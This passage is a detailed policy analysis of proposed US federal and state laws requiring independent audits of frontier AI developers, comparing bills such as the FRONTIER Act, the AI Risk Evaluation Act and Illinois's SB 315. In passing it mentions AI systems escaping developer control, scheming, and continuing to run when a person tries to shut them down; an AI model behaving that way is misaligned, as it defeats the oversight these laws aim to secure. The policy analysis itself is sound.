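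The rule against making an auditor's pay depend on the result applies only to the compliance audit. For IVOs, the bill requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules that ensure adequate independence. The bill still meets the independence test for a qualifying law, because nothing in it permits a developer to pay an IVO according to its verdict.

Once a developer has hired an IVO, the assessment runs continuously:

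1. The IVO obtains unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot soften it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it has responded, or will respond, to any recommended corrections.
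4. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
5. The developer passes the opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report in that time.

If the IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained an unexpected ability, it must report this within seven days rather than wait for its next report. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can order the developer to stop.

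The assessment also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally, so it could apply to internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Section 5 requires a developer to respond to each of its IVO's recommendations, and the developer faces penalties if it misleads the Under Secretary about its response. The section does not directly require the developer to make the recommended corrections, and the developer does not need a favourable report before it releases a model. However, the Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover when corrections become mandatory, so an IVO's power over a developer would depend largely on regulations that do not yet exist.

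The bill gives IVOs mixed incentives. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This should encourage IVOs to report problems. But people harmed by a model could almost never sue the IVO that approved it, because they would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury.

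### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that breaks either set of audit rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is more than a company that only just qualifies as large spends on AI in an average year. For a company at the threshold for the very large tier, it is about 11 per cent of yearly AI spending, a large but affordable sum.

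The US Attorney General could sue for these penalties, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. Trahan's office argued that shared enforcement in the June draft would keep the federal government from being a single point of failure. The July bill may not fully achieve that, because state officials opt in under procedures that the Under Secretary "may prescribe", and the bill does not specify what happens if there are none. An administration that disliked the Act could decline both to write the procedures and to bring cases. The audit duty would remain law, but companies would risk less by ignoring it.

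The emergency powers in section 8 are much stronger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except under section 8. These powers would not count as an audit requirement on either reading, because the Secretary could choose never to use them.

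### State laws and the missing expiry date

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the section is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

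This preemption is narrower than the June draft's, which would have displaced any state law that specifically targeted the development of AI models. The June preemption would have expired after three years, and DLA Piper noted that the draft's transparency and audit sections would have expired then too. The July bill has no expiry clause, so the audit requirement would continue indefinitely, and states could regulate those three subjects again only if Congress changed the law.

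Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected in July to the missing expiry date and to the timing. He argued that the Act would displace state laws immediately, while the private assurance market would take years to set up. He is right about the IVOs, but compliance audits would start sooner. If the Act passed in mid-2027, it would displace the Illinois audits due to begin in 2028, but large developers would have to hire their federal auditors by mid-2028, so the gap in compliance audits could be a matter of months.

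Carson also warned that loose drafting might let the clause override state laws about ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The text partly supports his concern. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, but section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Its incident-reporting category covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and most of the examples it lists could be far smaller than a catastrophe. A state that required the maker of a medical model to report dangerous failures might have to defend that rule in court.

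The word "new" is also ambiguous, because a state could argue that a law it passed before the Act does not impose a new obligation. The summary from Trahan's office shows that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws, but a judge would start with the text.

### A timeline for enactment on 30 June 2027

If the July text became law on the last day that counts, its deadlines would fall as follows.

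| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | The Act becomes law and section 9 begins to displace state rules |
| 27 December 2027 | Rules are due on frameworks, on IVO licensing, and on which changes to models and frameworks count as significant |
| 30 June 2028 | Large developers must have published frameworks, registered, and retained compliance auditors |
| Second half of 2028 or later | The first compliance audit reports probably appear |
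| One year after the first usable IVO licence | Very large developers must have retained an IVO |
| Within six months after that | The first IVO reports are due |

The bill requires a developer to hire its compliance auditor within a year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The developer's duty to follow its framework also begins on the hiring deadline, so an auditor who started work on 30 June 2028 might have little conduct to examine. Some developers already publish safety frameworks and may move faster, but otherwise the first useful reports could well come in 2029.

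The start of the IVO assessments is much harder to predict. If the Under Secretary issued the licensing rules exactly on time and licensed an organisation the same day, very large developers would have until 27 December 2028 to hire an IVO. That is close to the fastest possible schedule, and it leaves no time for anyone to apply under the new rules. If the first licence came in mid-2028, the duty would begin in mid-2029 and the first reports would arrive by the end of that year.

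An unwilling administration could delay the process further. The rules have to go through public notice and comment, which often takes longer than 180 days, and the bill does not require the Under Secretary to approve any applicant. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If his administration licensed nobody, no company would have to hire an IVO before January 2030. But the deadline starts to run for every very large developer once one licensed IVO has room for one client, and the bill makes no exception for a company that cannot find an IVO with space.

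These delays would affect what a Yes means in practice, though not the answer to the forecasting question. For at least a year after enactment, and perhaps for the rest of Trump's presidency, the compliance audit could be the only independent examination the Act required.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a revised bill. Ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on by 1 December, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues relay. Obernolte is the July bill's lead sponsor and the Republican who did most to write it. By early September that bill had gained no co-sponsors beyond the five who joined him at its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

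The largest change is to section 9, which would switch to floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Even audit laws can be hard to compare. For example, a state might require an audit every six months but let the company choose an auditor in which it holds shares. That law would be stricter than the federal one on frequency but weaker on independence. Until a court or an agency settled such cases, a developer might have to comply with both laws.

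The outline would also widen the reporting of safety incidents. The July bill already covers several kinds of event even when they cause no harm, including loss of control over a model and theft of its weights. It cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomed the shorter deadline after that week's events. A wider reporting duty would give the government more information, but it would not count towards either reading, because developers would be reporting on themselves.

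The revision's new audit duties concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The July bill covers this only indirectly. It would have IVOs assess the risks of a very large developer's internal use of its models, and it would require every large developer to send the government a summary of its own assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The revision would require developers to disclose more about recursive self-improvement and to undergo audits of it.

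Whether those audits would satisfy the strict reading depends on wording that Trahan has not published. They would if the clause required an outsider to judge whether the company could keep control of its automated research. If the auditor only had to confirm that the company's disclosures were accurate, the clause might satisfy neither reading, unless those disclosures formed part of the company's safety framework. Press accounts mention additions to the July bill's audit duties but no cuts. If the final text keeps both the compliance audit and the IVO assessment, the revised bill would qualify on both readings regardless of the new clause's wording.

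## Other federal bills and drafts

The FRONTIER Act would have private organisations examine AI developers. The main alternatives differ most over who should do this work. Anthropic's draft bill would also rely on private evaluators but give the government less control over them, while two bills already in Congress would use federal agencies. All three alternatives would qualify on both readings. Other proposals have no settled text, and some would require an audit of something other than a model's safety.

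### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would require third-party evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and return periodically. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the outcome (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The draft meets the strict reading because the evaluators would have to judge the risk from the models themselves, and developers could not refuse an evaluation.

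The draft grew out of a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's audits, it would therefore cover a start-up that spent heavily on research but had almost no revenue.

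Evaluators would face few requirements. Hashim, a critic of the draft, notes that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would make a token assessment harder to sell, but an unwilling administration could stall the system by withholding licences. It would have less power to stall one in which evaluators certify themselves, so Anthropic's version might produce evaluations sooner, though their quality would be less certain.

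An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading labs have disclosed has come near that level of harm. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

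Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim agrees it is weaker, though he thinks it has better provisions on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said the company will revise the clause that displaces state laws.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, when he published what he called an early outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that proved unsafe. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with "employee-like access", far more than most auditors get. A statute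 built on this outline would qualify on both readings, but the outline is a blog post, and a member of Congress would have to turn it into a bill.

### Testing by federal agencies

The American AI Security Act would make developers submit their models to the National Security Agency (NSA). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for the models it covers. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after substantial changes, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

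The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations or the government missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets a developer release a model without a favourable report. The bill qualifies on both readings because it makes the submission compulsory and the tests concern what the model can do. It relies on Commerce Department rules but still qualifies because it orders the department to write them.

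Trump's executive order of 2 June asks agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make a similar review mandatory, so to sign it Trump would have to accept the compulsion that his order ruled out.

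An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require the Energy Department to set up an AI testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Participation would be compulsory for any developer whose systems cross a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers might have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights, and could not deploy it until they had shown compliance, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A developer that disobeyed would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act's audit rules instead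 make $1 million a day the maximum for each violation.

The programme would study loss of control, scheming by AI systems, threats to critical infrastructure and the possible use of AI systems as weapons by foreign adversaries. It would also study the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Tests for those three harms would not count as safety evaluations, but the other risks are enough for the programme to qualify. The stated purpose of US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight. The bill should count even if that purpose makes the programme research rather than regulation, though the duty to take part and the bar on deployment make that a weak argument.

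Hawley and Blumenthal meant the programme to lead to a permanent system. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation, which could include licensing, certification or a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, welcomed the bill for allowing even nationalisation to be considered as a way to prevent or manage such systems. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had not advanced by June 2026.

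The most far-reaching proposal is the National AI Charter Act from Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and high-risk AI systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a legislative framework she has not introduced as a bill, and that it does not define "AI company". The testing requirement would qualify on both readings. Republicans seem unlikely to support the package, because it also includes provisions on union recognition, board seats and the separation of AI models from data centres.

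### Government testers or private auditors

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The point about clearances is strongest for weapons, because a private tester can test whether a model will discuss a nerve agent but may need classified knowledge to tell whether its advice would work.

The small number of frontier developers also favours government-run assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five in June and suggested that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. An agency would avoid the main weakness of auditors that developers choose and pay, which is that they risk losing a client if they write a harsh report.

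*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can attack a model and learn a lot, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Some of the strongest independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. The article predicts that licensed verification will draw investment and talent into the field. This is a good argument for spending more on the science of testing, but a weaker one against government testers, because an agency could hire the same groups as contractors.

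Government testing has its own problem with independence. In May the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design a federal review of new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review designed with the companies it covers would not be independent, and that most of the people able to evaluate frontier systems already work for those companies. Such a review would still pass the independence test for a qualifying law, but her objection affects how much the public should trust the results.

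The deadline in the American AI Security Act would make the law's force depend on the NSA's staffing. A president who disliked the law could leave posts empty and let models go on sale without a completed review. Private audits would be less exposed to such neglect, particularly the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, which needs no licence.

Government testing has Republican supporters too. Hawley and Lawler have backed mandatory versions, and Republican Senate leaders have discussed a role for government auditors. A question that counts only private "third-party" evaluators would exclude these routes, so it should get a lower probability.

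### Proposals without a settled text

The senators who have led talks on AI safety have been working on their own text rather than a Senate companion (an identical bill) to the FRONTIER Act. They are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September they were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the developers' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

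As Reuters' sources described it, this plan would not qualify on either reading because it would allow the secretary to test models without requiring it. But Klobuchar herself said she wanted developers to have to work with government experts "to verify and test models", and a law that required this would qualify on both readings. The answer could therefore depend on whether the final text says the secretary "may" or "shall" test.

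The senators have not agreed on a text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had reached a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said then that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. By November he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats will control the committee by then, so he will need their agreement even to hold a vote there.

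In the House, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. SAFE stands for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations, which suggests the government would do the evaluating. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy says companies ought to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". States could adopt stronger rules.

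The bill would qualify on both readings if the outside reviewers must examine the models, but only on the broad reading if they just have to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The title makes the first more likely, but the announcement doesn't identify the evaluator or mention a duty to submit to evaluation. The sponsors are still seeking expert advice on the text and coordinating with the relevant committees, so even a clear commitment in the outline could change.

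Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, uses the same short title for a different proposal. His SAFE AI Act, part of a framework he published in July, would create a process for testing and verifying AI models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The testing process would qualify only if developers had to use it, and because NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, the bill would need to state that obligation explicitly.

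Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has a framework that would require developers to report serious incidents promptly. According to Crowell & Moring, these include loss of control over an AI agent, dangerous cyber capabilities and the failure of critical safeguards. Self-reporting would not count as an independent audit. Her position matters because she has also taken part in the talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar.

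More proposals may arrive in January. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, lists "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities for AI legislation. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will enter the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violating them. Either proposal could lead to a qualifying law, and Wiener's could mean a compliance audit or a test of the model.

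### Bills that could cause a dispute over the result

In March the White House published its own legislative framework. It called on Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, the Associated Press reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with it. The president may therefore be more likely to sign laws on children or censorship than a law on catastrophic risk, and such laws can require audits that seem to qualify if one reads only the headline.

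The Kids Online Safety Act is hard to classify. The version that senators introduced in 2025 would make large online platforms publish yearly reports on the risks they pose to minors, based on independent third-party audits. The better verdict is No on both readings, because the bill regulates platforms on which users post and share material, and the auditor would examine the platform as a whole. The case for Yes is that the audits are compulsory and concern safety, some of the companies that run these platforms also build AI models, and the systems that choose what a child sees could be called AI. The verdict would change to Yes on both readings if Congress applied the same audit to companies that offer chatbots and the auditor had to judge whether the chatbot's safeguards protected children.

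Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a broad AI bill that includes third-party audits for viewpoint bias. An auditor might ask a model the same question about politicians from each party and compare the answers. These audits would be independent, so they could satisfy a loosely worded version of this report's question, but neither reading used here counts political bias as a safety risk. The rest of the bill still needs to be checked clause by clause, since a compulsory safety evaluation anywhere in the final law would be enough.

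Bills that create standards for evaluators can also be mistaken for audit requirements. Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for outside parties that test AI systems. It would help build an auditing profession, and a later law could make the guidelines binding. Until then developers could ignore them, so the Act would not count under either reading.

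The Stop Rogue AI Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's other AI proposal, would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Neither that account nor Crowell & Moring's mentions a duty on developers to undergo an evaluation, so the proposal would not count. Reporters could easily confuse it with the American AI Security Act, which has the same two sponsors and would count.

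### Bans and shutdown powers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring report that the bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Someone would have to test for those abilities to enforce the ban, but neither the ban nor the pause would by itself require developers to submit to an outside evaluation. The bill would count only if it also required developers to have their models examined by the new agency or another outsider, and the published summaries do not describe such a requirement.

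Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Supporters describe the bill as a basic safety mechanism, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The bill satisfies neither reading, because a developer could comply by building the switch and testing it itself. If an amendment required an outsider to confirm that the switch worked, the bill would satisfy the strict reading, because the switch is a safeguard on the model.

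### The proposals compared

The verdicts in the table apply to each proposal as its sponsors or the press had described it by early December. Bills already introduced will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

| Proposal | Evaluator | Compulsory? | Object | Strict reading | Broad reading | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes | Catastrophic risk from models and company practices | Yes | Yes | Private draft shown to lawmakers |
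| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA | Yes | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Yes | Yes | In House committees since November 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Yes | Loss of control, weapons, infrastructure and social harms | Yes | Yes | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Government testing facilities | Yes | Safety of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Framework |
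| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outside reviewer, probably federal | Probably | Safety of frontier models | Probably | Probably | Outline |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Government auditors | At the commerce secretary's choice | Harm from AI products | No, unless testing becomes compulsory | No, unless testing becomes compulsory | No agreed text |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Process led by NIST | Unclear | Testing and verification of models | Only if compulsory | Only if compulsory | Framework |
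| Cantwell's framework | None for incident reports | No outside evaluation described | Safety and security incidents | No | No | Framework |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Independent auditor | Yes | Risks to minors on large platforms | No, but open to dispute | No, but open to dispute | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Viewpoint audits in Blackburn's draft | Third-party auditor | Yes | Political bias | No | No | Draft |
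| VET AI Act (Hickenlooper) | Outside evaluators using NIST guidelines | No | Testing of AI systems | No | No | First introduced in 2024 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | None | No | Control of AI agents | No | No | Announced in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | None described | No evaluation duty described | Prohibition and pause | No | No | Introduced in September 2026 |
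| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | None | No evaluation duty | Ability to shut systems down | No | No | Introduced in July 2026 |

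## State audit laws and voluntary federal arrangements

Several states have already voted on proposals similar to those Congress is debating. The results vary widely, even among states that Democrats control, and show which parts of an audit requirement tend to survive negotiation.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to have independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers that cross the same computing threshold as in the FRONTIER Act and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act. A company that crosses the thresholds later gets 90 days to comply.

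Section 10 requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, release a transparency report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of models. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The Illinois audit is therefore broader than the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, which covers only the framework. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, but its own tests suggested otherwise, an Illinois auditor would have reason to report this even if the company had followed its framework.

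It is still a compliance audit, so a federal copy of the Illinois clause would satisfy only the broad reading.

Illinois does not license auditors. Any competent firm with no financial ties to the developer may conduct the audit, and its fee may not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would set the same rules for its compliance audit. The Illinois auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, but the state law does not mention access to staff and systems, which the federal bill would guarantee.

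The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, as under the federal bill. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted reports that state officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain some anyway.

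The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for companies of this size, and close to what Brundage and colleagues estimate a limited or moderate audit would cost. A company that cared only about the fine would buy the cheapest audit that complied, so the quality of the audits will depend heavily on reputation and on what the published reports reveal.

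Illinois Senate Bill 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. Its sponsor, the Democratic senator Mary Edly-Allen, had filed a replacement for the whole text on 19 May (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026). The audit clause in that amendment is the same as the one Pritzker signed seven weeks later. Edly-Allen argued for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers.

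No Republican in the Illinois House voted against the audit bill, which is some evidence that a federal bill could win the Republican votes it will need in the Senate. But the Illinois Republicans were a minority voting on a bill that was going to pass anyway. Republican U.S. senators can block a bill, and some will be reluctant to oppose a president of their own party.

### Are there enough auditors?

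The main practical objection to an audit mandate is that nobody certifies AI safety auditors and the field has no settled standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is little agreement on what those are for frontier AI. One auditor might read a company's policies and interview a few managers while another examines test logs and source code, and both could claim to have met the standard.

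One reply is that the law allows time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise it needs. A legal requirement also gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people, which they may not do while audits are voluntary.

A compliance audit doesn't need an agreed measure of safety, because the company's own framework provides the criteria. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised. An accounting firm could do much of this work with a few outside specialists. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, who want far deeper audits, considered the most limited kind they describe already achievable.

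These replies work well for a yearly compliance audit of a handful of companies. They are less convincing for a safety evaluation, because the evaluator has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and researchers still disagree about how much testing is enough. Lawmakers who take the objection seriously can delay the start date or require only a compliance audit, and Illinois did both. Only requiring a compliance audit would affect the forecasting question, because such a law would fail the strict reading.

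### How New York lost its audit clause

New York's RAISE Act once had a similar requirement. As introduced, the bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors to verify compliance and send yearly reports to the state attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's governor has unusual power over bills the legislature has passed. By tradition, lawmakers don't send her a bill until she asks, and she can wait until the end of the year. In the meantime she can negotiate changes known as chapter amendments, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul opened the talks with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, which has no audit requirement. Legislators accepted a complete rewrite based on that text and won only a few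 changes to strengthen it, City & State (2025) reported.

Sources differ on when the audit clause was removed. NYU Stern's centre writes that the legislature passed the clause and that it was dropped in later negotiations. MultiState mentions it only when describing the bill as introduced, so legislators may have removed it before the governor's rewrite.

Governor Hochul signed New York's replacement law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the earlier version in full. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it does not have to use outside evaluators. The list of violations does not include failing to undergo an audit.

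Some summaries of New York's law still describe the older bill. Levi and colleagues, for example, say that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 100 people and that a frontier model must have more than $100 million in computing costs. The enacted text sets the catastrophic risk threshold at more than 50 people and defines a frontier model by training operations alone.

Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state senate, has since tried to restore the audit with the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced in May. The bill would require yearly third-party verification and, from 2029, allow only state-accredited verifiers. It goes further than Illinois in some respects. The verifier would check whether the company's redactions were justified, point out where its framework was too vague to audit, and publish its own summary of the findings.

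New York's experience suggests that the text negotiators start from matters a great deal. Once they were working from SB 53, supporters of audits had to get the audit clause restored rather than just defend it. The same could happen in Congress if House and Senate negotiators started from a bill that required only disclosure.

### California's rules for auditors

California has passed three laws related to audits, but none requires developers to undergo one. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. According to MultiState, the state's expert group had recommended third-party audits, but the final law left them out.

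California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state list of approved assessors. The Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name, but SB 813 does not require anyone who develops or deploys AI to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the chaptered text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, called it a voluntary framework and said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

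In 2025 the bill would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply, an analysis by the California State Assembly shows. The final law includes neither the protection from lawsuits nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

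Newsom also signed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, only people on a state register may sell or conduct the AI audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must meet independence standards and may not negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it. Legislators weakened this bill too. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit.

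These two laws could make a later mandate easier. If California's legislature adopts Newsom's November recommendation of compulsory independent testing, the state will already have a way to identify competent testers. But the laws come too late to help Illinois much, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audits begin and its register opens a year later.

### Utah and the pattern across the states

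In early 2026 the White House sent a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill came from Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who objected to a three-year block on state rules. It failed in a Republican-controlled legislature, though the letter may not have been decisive. The White House opposed the bill before the summer's incidents and before Trump agreed to an accord that includes outside audits, but the bill was milder than any of the qualifying federal bills.

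| State measure | What happened to independent assessment | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
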